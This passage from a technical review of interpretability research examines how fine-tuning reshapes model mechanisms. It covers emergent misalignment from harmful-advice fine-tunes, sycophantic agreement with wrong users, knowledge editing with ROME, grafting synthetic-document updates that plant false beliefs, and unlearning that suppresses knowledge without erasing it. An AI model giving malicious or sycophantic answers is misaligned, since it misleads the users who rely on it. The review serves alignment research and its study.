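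These changes can produce the same behavior, as a small example shows. Let z measure how strongly a prompt activates some direction, and suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = 2(z − 2). When z is 3, s is 2 and the model agrees 88 percent of the time. Every change in the table lowers s to −2, which reduces the rate to 12 percent. The last column gives the rate after a researcher steers the trained model by adding 2 along the original direction.

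| Change | What training did | New score | Agreement after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | The output no longer depends on z | −2 (fixed) | 12% |
| Rotated | The output depends on a perpendicular direction, where the activation is 1 | 2(1 − 2) = −2 | 12% |
| Bypassed | The prompt activates the original direction less, so z is 1 | 2(1 − 2) = −2 | 88% |
| Reweighted | The threshold rises from 2 to 4 | 2(3 − 4) = −2 | 88% |
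| Opposed | A new component subtracts 4 | 2(3 − 2) − 4 = −2 | 88% |

Steering brings the behavior back in three of the five cases. It fails when training has removed the behavior, but steering along the old direction also fails after a rotation, even though steering along the new one would work. A failed attempt to revive a behavior is therefore not enough to show that training removed it.

Gupta and colleagues write that earlier studies often found that fine-tuning strengthens, wraps or bypasses existing mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues (2024) reported strengthening in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a study of how models keep track of which object is where. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) described a thin "wrapper" around intact capabilities in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A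 Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO taught a model to bypass its mechanisms for toxic text without removing them.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether training rewrites a representation, as in the rotated case, or leaves it in place and reweights it, which includes bypassing it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to increase or decrease its sycophancy and its repetitiveness. For each behavior, they selected the MLP neurons that best predicted it and found a small subspace containing most of the variation in those neurons. They measured how much this subspace overlapped with the original model's, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The average overlap was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT did not restore the original subspace.

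Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behavior's geometry, while reward-based training mostly reweights it. But DPO may have preserved the geometry because it barely changed the behavior. On both of the study's behavioral measures, the DPO runs meant to increase a behavior ended within 0.04 of those meant to reduce it, while the corresponding SFT runs ended 0.05 to 0.44 apart. A fairer comparison would use SFT and DPO runs that changed the behavior by the same amount.

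### Three misaligned models with heads in common

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because several datasets can produce it from one starting model. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads responsible in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained respectively on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice, and dangerous extreme sports recommendations.

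For each fine-tune, they took the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers as a misalignment direction. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tune into the original model, and ranked all 368 heads before layer 23 by how far this turned the residual stream at that layer toward the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for every fine-tune: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21, and head 3 in layer 18.

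Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the top heads affect behavior by replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with those from the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on nine prompts, each answered 16 times.

| Fine-tune | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
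| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment without making the answers less coherent, so these heads do contribute to it. But more than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained, and other components could be responsible for those.

Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another and measured how strongly the model preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones. The financial model's preference fell from 0.013 to −0.107 when those heads were given the original model's outputs. With the medical model's outputs it was −0.037, which recovers 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or about 58 percent. When recovery was calculated for each prompt and then averaged, the six possible transfers recovered 59 to 119 percent. The heads therefore have partly interchangeable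 effects on this preference, but Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether transplants have the same effect when a model writes its own answers.

### How surprising the overlap is

If each fine-tune's top five were a random selection, any particular head would make one list with probability 5/368. The expected number on all three lists would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001,

so finding three looks like overwhelming evidence of a shared mechanism. But this baseline makes the result look more surprising than it is, because it treats every head as equally likely to be chosen and the three lists as independent.

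All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, just below the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect. If only the 96 heads in those six layers were realistic candidates, the expected number of shared heads would rise to 96 × (5/96)³ ≈ 0.014, which is still too small for depth alone to explain the overlap.

A larger problem is that the three fine-tunes started from identical weights, and certain heads in the original model may carry a large part of almost any change in how it gives advice. The runs also used the same seed setting, and the researchers ranked heads with the same prompts and the same pairs of answers, all of which came from the medical model.

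In a fourth model, trained on harmless medical advice, replacing the medical model's five heads barely changed the fourth model's preferences. This is some evidence that the heads are specific to misalignment. But Haseeb and Tahir did not rank the fourth model's own heads, so the question remains open. If the same three heads had ranked highest there too, the overlap would mostly reflect how this checkpoint responds to training on advice.

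### A persona that was already there

More direct evidence of inheritance comes from the model before any harmful training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code, and summarized the differences for each as a four-dimensional subspace. The overlap between the subspaces for different subjects averaged 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

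Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from the residual stream at every step. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 percent when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised its misaligned answers from 0 to as much as 45.4 percent. A representation already in the model is therefore enough to produce broad misalignment.

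It is less clear that fine-tuning spreads misalignment by recruiting this subspace. Removing the subspace during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, which may be why the misalignment did not spread. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36 percent of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit it out of the weights afterward left the tendency toward misalignment in place. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so it is unknown whether the subspace came from pretraining or instruction tuning.

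Work at OpenAI fits the idea that fine-tuning adjusts existing representations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used SAEs to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activity fell most after fine-tuning was associated with the original model's helpful-assistant persona. Steering with that feature reduced the misalignment score to below 1 percent. These findings suggest that harmful training strengthens the toxic persona and weakens the helpful-assistant persona.

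### Whether there is one misalignment direction

Nadaf compared three published fine-tunes and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Anna Soligo and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2025, reporting cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between models misaligned by different datasets.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this agreement doesn't extend to insecure code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the direction from fine-tuning on medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one from financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3 percent.

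The format of the data appears to matter as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code without changing its content, and in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original one. Across the datasets they converted, changing the format alone reduced the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tunes and the three that Nadaf compared all learned from advice, so a model misaligned by insecure code might rely on different heads, even if it started from the same checkpoint.

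The original model seems to influence where misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports predicting alignment scores from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. We would expect these results if training adjusts an inherited mechanism, but a newly built mechanism could produce the same pattern if it responded to anything that resembled its training data.

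Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. They reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more training on risky advice didn't bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and more training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

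Rao and colleagues also looked for a sharp turn in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. The turns they found did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. This weakens the case for treating such turns as an internal sign of misalignment, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from replacing heads, which directly changed the models' answers. It is also a reason to check whether misalignment directions partly encode length or style, as Haseeb and Tahir say theirs might.

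### A circuit for following hints

The best evidence that post-training adjusts an inherited circuit comes from Gupta and colleagues' study of misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. A hint could be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", an invented reply presented as the model's own, an irrelevant detail about a wrong option, or a copy of the question with the wrong answer marked. In three instruction-tuned models, they reset eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint, which restored the right answer in 69 to 92 percent of the cases where a hint had changed it. Resetting eight random heads restored it in at most 8 percent.

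They then tested whether post-training had built this circuit. They copied the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a version of Tulu-3-8B trained with SFT. The modified model followed the hints on 81 to 82 percent of the test items, compared with 80 percent before, so training's changes to those weights don't explain why the trained model follows hints. But the copied heads still receive input from layers that training changed, so the difference between the base and trained models could begin earlier in the network.

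In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the new models followed hints on 86 to 94 percent of the test items. The full Tulu SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80 percent. In the new models, resetting the eight heads previously found in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54 to 73 percent of the answers that hints had changed.

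Some of the effect required no training. Placing eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate from 22 to 69 percent. The rates are high partly because Gupta and colleagues chose questions on which an already trained model gives in to hints. Even so, a prompt can't change the weights, so the base model must already have had most of the mechanism.

The effect of hints grew between the DPO and later reinforcement learning checkpoints in 12 of 13 comparisons. The size of the effect also depends on the training recipe, since Meta's instruction-tuned Llama was less affected by hints than the final Tulu model built from the same base.

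### Swapping attention between checkpoints

The attention swaps from the previous section tested whether attention accounts for this increase. The table shows what share of the difference between checkpoints each swap transferred, including single-layer swaps in Tulu.

| Layers in the swap | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 72–73% | 61–62% |
| Layer 17 alone | 64–68% | Not tested |
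| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 88–89% | Not tested |
| Later random sets of six layers | Below 30% | Below 30% |

Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers should transfer more than twice as much as the strongest control. The middle layers did not meet this criterion in Tulu, because two random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains a head with a strong effect on the answer, transferred 63 to 74 percent. The later random sets in the table, 20 for each model, exclude all the layers that the researchers had linked to the circuit. Excluding layer 17 is reasonable, but the new controls are less independent because the researchers noticed that layer's role on the same questions they used for the later test.

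The swap also worked for other kinds of hint, transferring 48 to 78 percent in the three cases where the checkpoints measurably differed. This shows that a difference in where the models attend is enough to produce most of the difference in behavior, without any new attention head. The swap doesn't identify which weights changed, because a layer's attention pattern depends on everything the earlier layers computed.

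The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. When models wrote free-form answers, resetting the circuit reversed about 16 percent of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, where resetting random heads reversed nearly as many. The circuit is therefore specific to following hints in multiple-choice questions and is not the general mechanism of sycophancy.

### When a head counts as new

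Park and colleagues reached a different conclusion about reasoning, describing the heads that joined their mathematics circuits during post-training as novel and functionally specialized. But fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a transformer, so a "new" head must be an existing one that has taken on a new function or become important enough to pass the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the head already performed the same function in the base model, but with a smaller effect.

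A model can also change which heads it relies on while its weights stay the same. Park and colleagues examined models that let users turn explicit reasoning on or off, and found no heads dedicated to thinking. Turning reasoning off engaged a broader but less efficient set of heads. Researchers who compare a base model with its fine-tuned version therefore need to keep the format and reasoning mode the same, or they may mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

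### Similar scores, different access

A small 2026 experiment with Qwen3-8B shows why the method used to suppress a behavior matters. The model learned to praise users who gave correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, and afterward it also agreed with 52 percent of wrong answers. The experiment compared two ways of suppressing this sycophancy. Inoculation prompting includes an instruction to agree with the user in the training prompts and omits it in testing. Reflection training starts with the sycophantic model and teaches it to comment on what should matter in such an exchange.

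| Measure | Inoculation prompting | Reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users, main test | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Agreement after the instruction "Always agree with the user" | 97.4% | 37.4% |
| Agreement after steering at layer 18 | 46% | 4% |
| Disputes with users who were right | 14.7% | 54.3% |

Both models scored well on the main test, but a single sentence brought back nearly all of the inoculated model's sycophancy. This is consistent with training having bypassed or reweighted the mechanism behind it. The reflection model was harder to push back into agreement, but its sycophancy mechanism may still have been present. It also disputed more than half of the correct answers, so training may have given it a general tendency to disagree that counteracts that mechanism.

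The experiment used one model, one seed and one artificial task, so a rerun might produce a different gap. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a broader test with four seeds and 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions. In the more effective position, the prompts reduced sycophantic agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points. But the models genuinely corrected the user in less than 0.6 percent of responses under every condition, so most of the responses that no longer agreed were unhelpful in other ways.

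## What this means for editing a model at a chosen location

Fine-tuning may leave an old mechanism in place and change only how the model uses it. Knowledge editing is an attempt to be more direct: researchers change selected weights to correct one fact without retraining the model. The usual approach, called locate-then-edit, depends on three premises:

1. The fact has a location, meaning a small set of components that the model uses to recall it.
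2. A test can find that location.
3. Changing the weights there changes the fact and little else.

Within one model, multiple realizability casts doubt on the first premise, because a fact that several components can supply has no single location. Non-identifiability casts doubt on the second, because a test may pick out just one of several circuits that fit equally well. The third can still hold when the first fails, as long as editing some location in the network gives good control over the answer.

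Reusing the location in another model requires a fourth premise, that the second model recalls the fact in the same place. Differences between training runs could make this premise false.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known version of both steps. Their test, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. To find where a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they run it three times:

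1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, then restoring the activation recovers (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or half, of the lost probability.

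Across 1,000 facts tested in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had large effects on the model's predictions. MLP blocks contributed most of this, with an average effect of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks look up properties of the subject and that later attention layers copy them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well, so they did not assume that each fact could be stored in only one layer.

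Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns keys into values. It also has three steps:

1. **Find the key k.** This is the activity of the block's neurons at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name.
2. **Find the value v.** The researchers search for an output of the block that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it describes the subject in general.
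3. **Insert the pair.** They replace W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which turns k into v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to keep the disturbance to them small.

A simple example that ignores C shows the side effects. Suppose W turns the key (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) into (0, 3). Making the first key produce (5, 1) means adding (3, 1) to the first column of W. The second key still produces (0, 3) because it is perpendicular to the first. But a key that overlaps with both, such as (0.6, 0.8), now produces (3, 3) instead of (1.2, 2.4). An edit can therefore affect subjects with similar keys. It can also affect other facts about the same subject, because the key represents the subject and not the property being edited.

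In GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100 percent of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18, within the range that tracing had highlighted. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

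### Tracing compared with edit success

That agreement was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is an increase of 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, which scores 0.75.

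If it helps to edit where the model stores a fact, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was instead slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit scores each factor explained:

| Used to predict the edit score | Variation explained |
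|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

A ceiling effect probably contributes to this result. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was hardly more useful when scores had more room to improve. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in scores, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

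The choice of layer still matters, but a good choice seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of three models. One fixed layer was usually almost as good as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 0.999 on one dataset and 0.826 on another, while choosing the best layer for each fact scored 1.000 and 0.890. The good layers were similar across datasets, but their position differed between models. Datta and colleagues could predict good layers from gradients, and edits at the predicted layers generally worked better than edits at layers chosen by causal tracing.

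The link between tracing and editing may also vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The study compared layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the high correlation does not show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

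There is also some evidence against the second premise, that the test finds a stable location. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the same fact about the Eiffel Tower at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three wordings the prompt used. An engineer who edits a single layer would have to choose among them.

### Equally good edits at random heads

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

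The steering directions came from the same activations as the probes, so the method may have worked badly on heads where the probes were inaccurate. This possibility weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that the selected heads carry truthfulness. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best achievable edit at each set of heads, using preference optimization to favor true answers over false ones, with a LoRA update restricted to that set.

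The optimized edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training with no restriction on the heads, and it often worked just as well at random sets of 16. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads was enough to match the unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have a special connection to truthfulness. But the experiment shows that a successful edit, even at a single head, does not establish where a behavior is located. The experiment covers only one model and one behavior, so it doesn't show how often inferring a behavior's location from a successful edit gives the wrong answer.

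### Overriding a mechanism without touching it

An edit can change a model's answer even when it misses the component that produced the original answer, because every component adds to the same residual stream. Suppose an MLP block in layer 15 adds 6 units to the score for "Seattle", and an edit in layer 5 adds 9 units to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 15 works as before. If the edit adds only 4 units on a differently worded prompt, the model answers "Seattle" again.

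Hase and colleagues suggested that this kind of override could explain their results, summarizing the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, the edit gives the model a second mechanism that competes with the original one. A successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the layer originally stored the fact.

Later studies of edited models support this explanation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared successful and failed edits. It found that in successful edits, middle and late attention layers mostly promote the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppress the old one. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found attention heads in later layers that still carried the original answer after editing. Ablating these heads made the original answer less likely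 and the new one more likely.

Part of the override seems to come from attention. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that edits change how strongly later tokens attend to the edited subject. Blocking this shift made hard-to-edit facts much harder to change. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), researchers trained a sparse mask on a small set of edits to remove the excess attention. The mask also recovered the original answers for edited facts outside that set. An override may therefore be enough to correct an outdated answer, but not to remove knowledge.

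### Location and side effects

Even if many locations allow a successful edit, some may cause less damage than others. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiNE, a method that edits individual neurons. It multiplies each neuron's activity by how much the neuron's output favors the old answer, then changes the output weights of the highest-scoring neurons. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B, including versions of FiNE that chose neurons at random or from a single layer.

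| Method | New answer given | New answer given when the prompt uses another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| ROME without its localization step | 96.8% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| FiNE, random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| FiNE, layer 5 only | 99.0% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| FiNE, layer 25 only | 100.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |

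FiNE preserved other facts about the subject far better than ROME, but precise localization explains little of that difference, because editing random neurons preserved those facts almost as well. A more likely explanation is that FiNE changed far fewer weights, about 97,000 compared with ROME's 45 million.

The comparison between layers is better evidence that location matters. Edits in layers 5 and 25 almost always produced the new answer, but those in layer 5 were about four times as likely to change other facts as those in layer 25. Choosing the right neurons also helped the model give the new answer when a prompt used another name for the subject. In GPT-J, editing random neurons instead lowered even the basic success rate, from 99.8 to 85.6 percent. Models edited with FiNE wrote more repetitive text than those edited with ROME.

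Side effects also depend on what an edit is designed to protect, so choosing a good location is not enough to limit the damage. Researchers usually estimate the matrix C from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated it from text generated by the model being edited. Before editing, Qwen3-8B solved 88.2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. After 20,000 edits with a method that uses C, it solved 10.9 percent with the Wikipedia estimate and 79.9 percent with the new one.

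### Using a location in another model

Kwon and colleagues also traced factual recall in three base models and their post-trained versions. After post-training, the layer with the largest effect was still layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and moved only from 11 to 12 in OLMo2-7B, but in Qwen3-8B it moved from 8 to 14. The six layers they would edit in Qwen moved from 6–11 to 12–17, with no overlap.

In Qwen, post-training seems to have made a later layer more important without disabling the earlier one. Layer 14's effect rose from 0.70 to 1.11, while layer 8's hardly changed, going from 0.83 to 0.81. An edit at layer 8 might therefore still work. These estimates are rough, since only 48 of the 100 test prompts were usable for the base model and 41 for the post-trained one.

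Model families can differ in the type of component involved as well as its depth. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that restoring early MLP blocks had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. But when they held those attention layers at their corrupted values, the effects barely fell. A third test, which set the layers' outputs to zero, again pointed to attention. An editor who moves from Llama to Qwen therefore can't assume that the same type of component is the right target, and may get conflicting results from different tests.

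### Moving a weight change between checkpoints

Researchers can also carry over a trained weight change without locating the behavior at all. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, described a method they call grafting. They train a base model on synthetic documents that present certain claims as true, then add the resulting weight update to the post-trained version of the same model:

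grafted weights = post-trained weights + update learned on the base model.

They compared grafting with training the post-trained model directly on the documents. In Qwen3-14B, both methods made the model treat the documents' invented companies and products as real, with average probabilities of 98 percent after grafting and 95 percent after direct training. But direct training also made the model more likely to treat unrelated inventions as real. The original model rated real things 87 percentage points more likely to exist than made-up ones. That gap was 70 points after grafting and 31 after direct training.

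One update can also work on several later checkpoints. Nutter and colleagues trained an update on OLMo-3-32B before post-training and added it to checkpoints from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On the final instruction-tuned checkpoint, the gap between real and made-up things was 69.5 points, close to the original 72.1. Updates learned at later stages reduced the gap to between 41.8 and 48.7. But the grafted model showed the intended behavior less strongly, scoring 42 out of 100, compared with 57 after direct training.

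Emergent misalignment was harder to graft. Training Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice made 15 percent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, but the grafted update produced almost no misalignment at normal strength. Multiplying the update by 3 raised the rate to 15.8 percent. Someone who tested only at normal strength could have wrongly concluded that the update did not transfer.

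These results suggest that post-training preserves enough of a model's internal coordinates for an earlier weight change to keep working. They don't show that a belief stays in the same layer, because the researchers transferred a complete update without testing its parts separately. The transfers were also all between checkpoints of the same lineage. McCann's separately trained Pythia models differed by what looked like a random rotation, so an update copied from one to another would probably write in the wrong directions unless someone rotated it first.

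## What this means for removing knowledge from chosen parameters

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for example because the model has memorized someone's personal details. It requires more than editing, for which researchers need to find only one place that controls the answer. To remove a fact, they have to disable every realizer, meaning every mechanism by which the model could still produce it, because the knowledge can return through any one they miss.

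The more routes there are, the more likely a search is to miss one. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each route, independently of the others, it has a 59 percent chance of finding all of them when there are five and a 35 percent chance when there are ten.

A model can retain access to a fact in other languages after unlearning it in one. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, made models forget facts in one language, then checked whether the facts were still accessible across 174 combinations of language and script. Fewer than 20 percent of the alternatives showed as much forgetting as the original. Unlearning in every language at once did more damage to facts the models were supposed to keep. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, facts had a large component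 shared between languages and smaller components specific to each language. Removing the shared component caused forgetting across languages, while removing a language-specific component mainly affected that language. If a method removed only a language-specific component, testing in that language alone could wrongly suggest that the fact was gone.

### Targeting the layers that look facts up

Changing some components may block more of the routes to a fact than changing others. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) divided factual recall into two stages, much as Meng and colleagues had. MLP blocks first look up the fact, and other components then extract the requested information and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected causal tracing and similar methods to favor the extraction components, because these methods measure a component's effect on the output.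 Changing only the extraction components would leave the fact in the residual stream, where other components could still read it.

They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components. The lookup and output-based methods could change the same number of weights.

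When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than any others, by a margin of over 40 percent. After further training, about 20 percent of the forgotten information returned in these models, compared with as much as 63 percent in models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing. Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the output-based edits, but much less well after the lookup edits.

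The probe result partly follows from the method, since Guo and colleagues had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers. The result on further training comes from a single task, because in the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. The multiple-choice result is stronger, and it also held for a more varied set of facts. It adds to Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing doesn't predict whether an edit will succeed. An edit may work in many locations for the original prompt but in only some of them when the question takes another form. But finding the lookup layers required a manual analysis of each model, so the result doesn't give researchers a location they can reuse in other models.

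### Forgetting from the wrong place

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) were more skeptical in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They taught two models the answers to 4,000 questions about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of those answers by changing value vectors. Each neuron in an MLP block has a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activity.

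Three published localization methods each picked the 10 percent of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the authors the model was meant to forget. Restricting unlearning to a random 10 percent gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of them. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the random choice scored 0.529 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the three methods scored 0.491 to 0.525.

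Those methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They first trained each model on the authors it would keep, then on the remaining authors while changing only a random 10 percent of the value vectors. They compared unlearning in those vectors with unlearning in a non-overlapping random set of the same size.

The correct region gave no detectable advantage with any of four unlearning methods in either model (all p-values were above 0.3). With one method, the correct region scored 0.619 in Llama and the wrong one 0.625. The researchers also tried training each MLP block to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten. Changing the wrong region worked about as well as changing the correct one.

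These results show that researchers can suppress knowledge without changing the weights that store it. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the knowledge came back after further training, so the results don't show that it is gone. For example, suppose a neuron has ten inputs, all equal to 1 when the model reads a certain name, and all its weights start at 0. Training stores the name by raising the first two weights to 1, so the neuron outputs 2. We can bring the output back to 0 by returning those two weights to 0, which erases what was stored, or by setting the third and fourth weights to −1, which only cancels it.

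| Situation | Output after erasing | Output after canceling |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 0 | 0 |
| A prompt where the third and fourth inputs are 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The original prompt, after later training halves the negative weights | 0 | 1 |

The two changes are indistinguishable on the original prompt, but the canceled knowledge can return.

### Planting personal data in known weights

In July 2026, researchers released a testbed for checking whether unlearning changes the weights that store the knowledge. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people, including email addresses and driver's license numbers. They divided the people into groups and assigned each group a separate, randomly chosen 5 percent of the model's weights. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights.

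To measure an unlearning method's precision, the researchers gave each weight a score based on how much the method changed it, or how far it reversed the change from training. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the correct set scores higher than a random weight outside it. For example, suppose two weights in the set score 5 and 2, and two outside it score 3 and 1. The weight from the set scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the precision is 0.75. Perfect precision is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favorable one for each method.

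They tested three existing methods:

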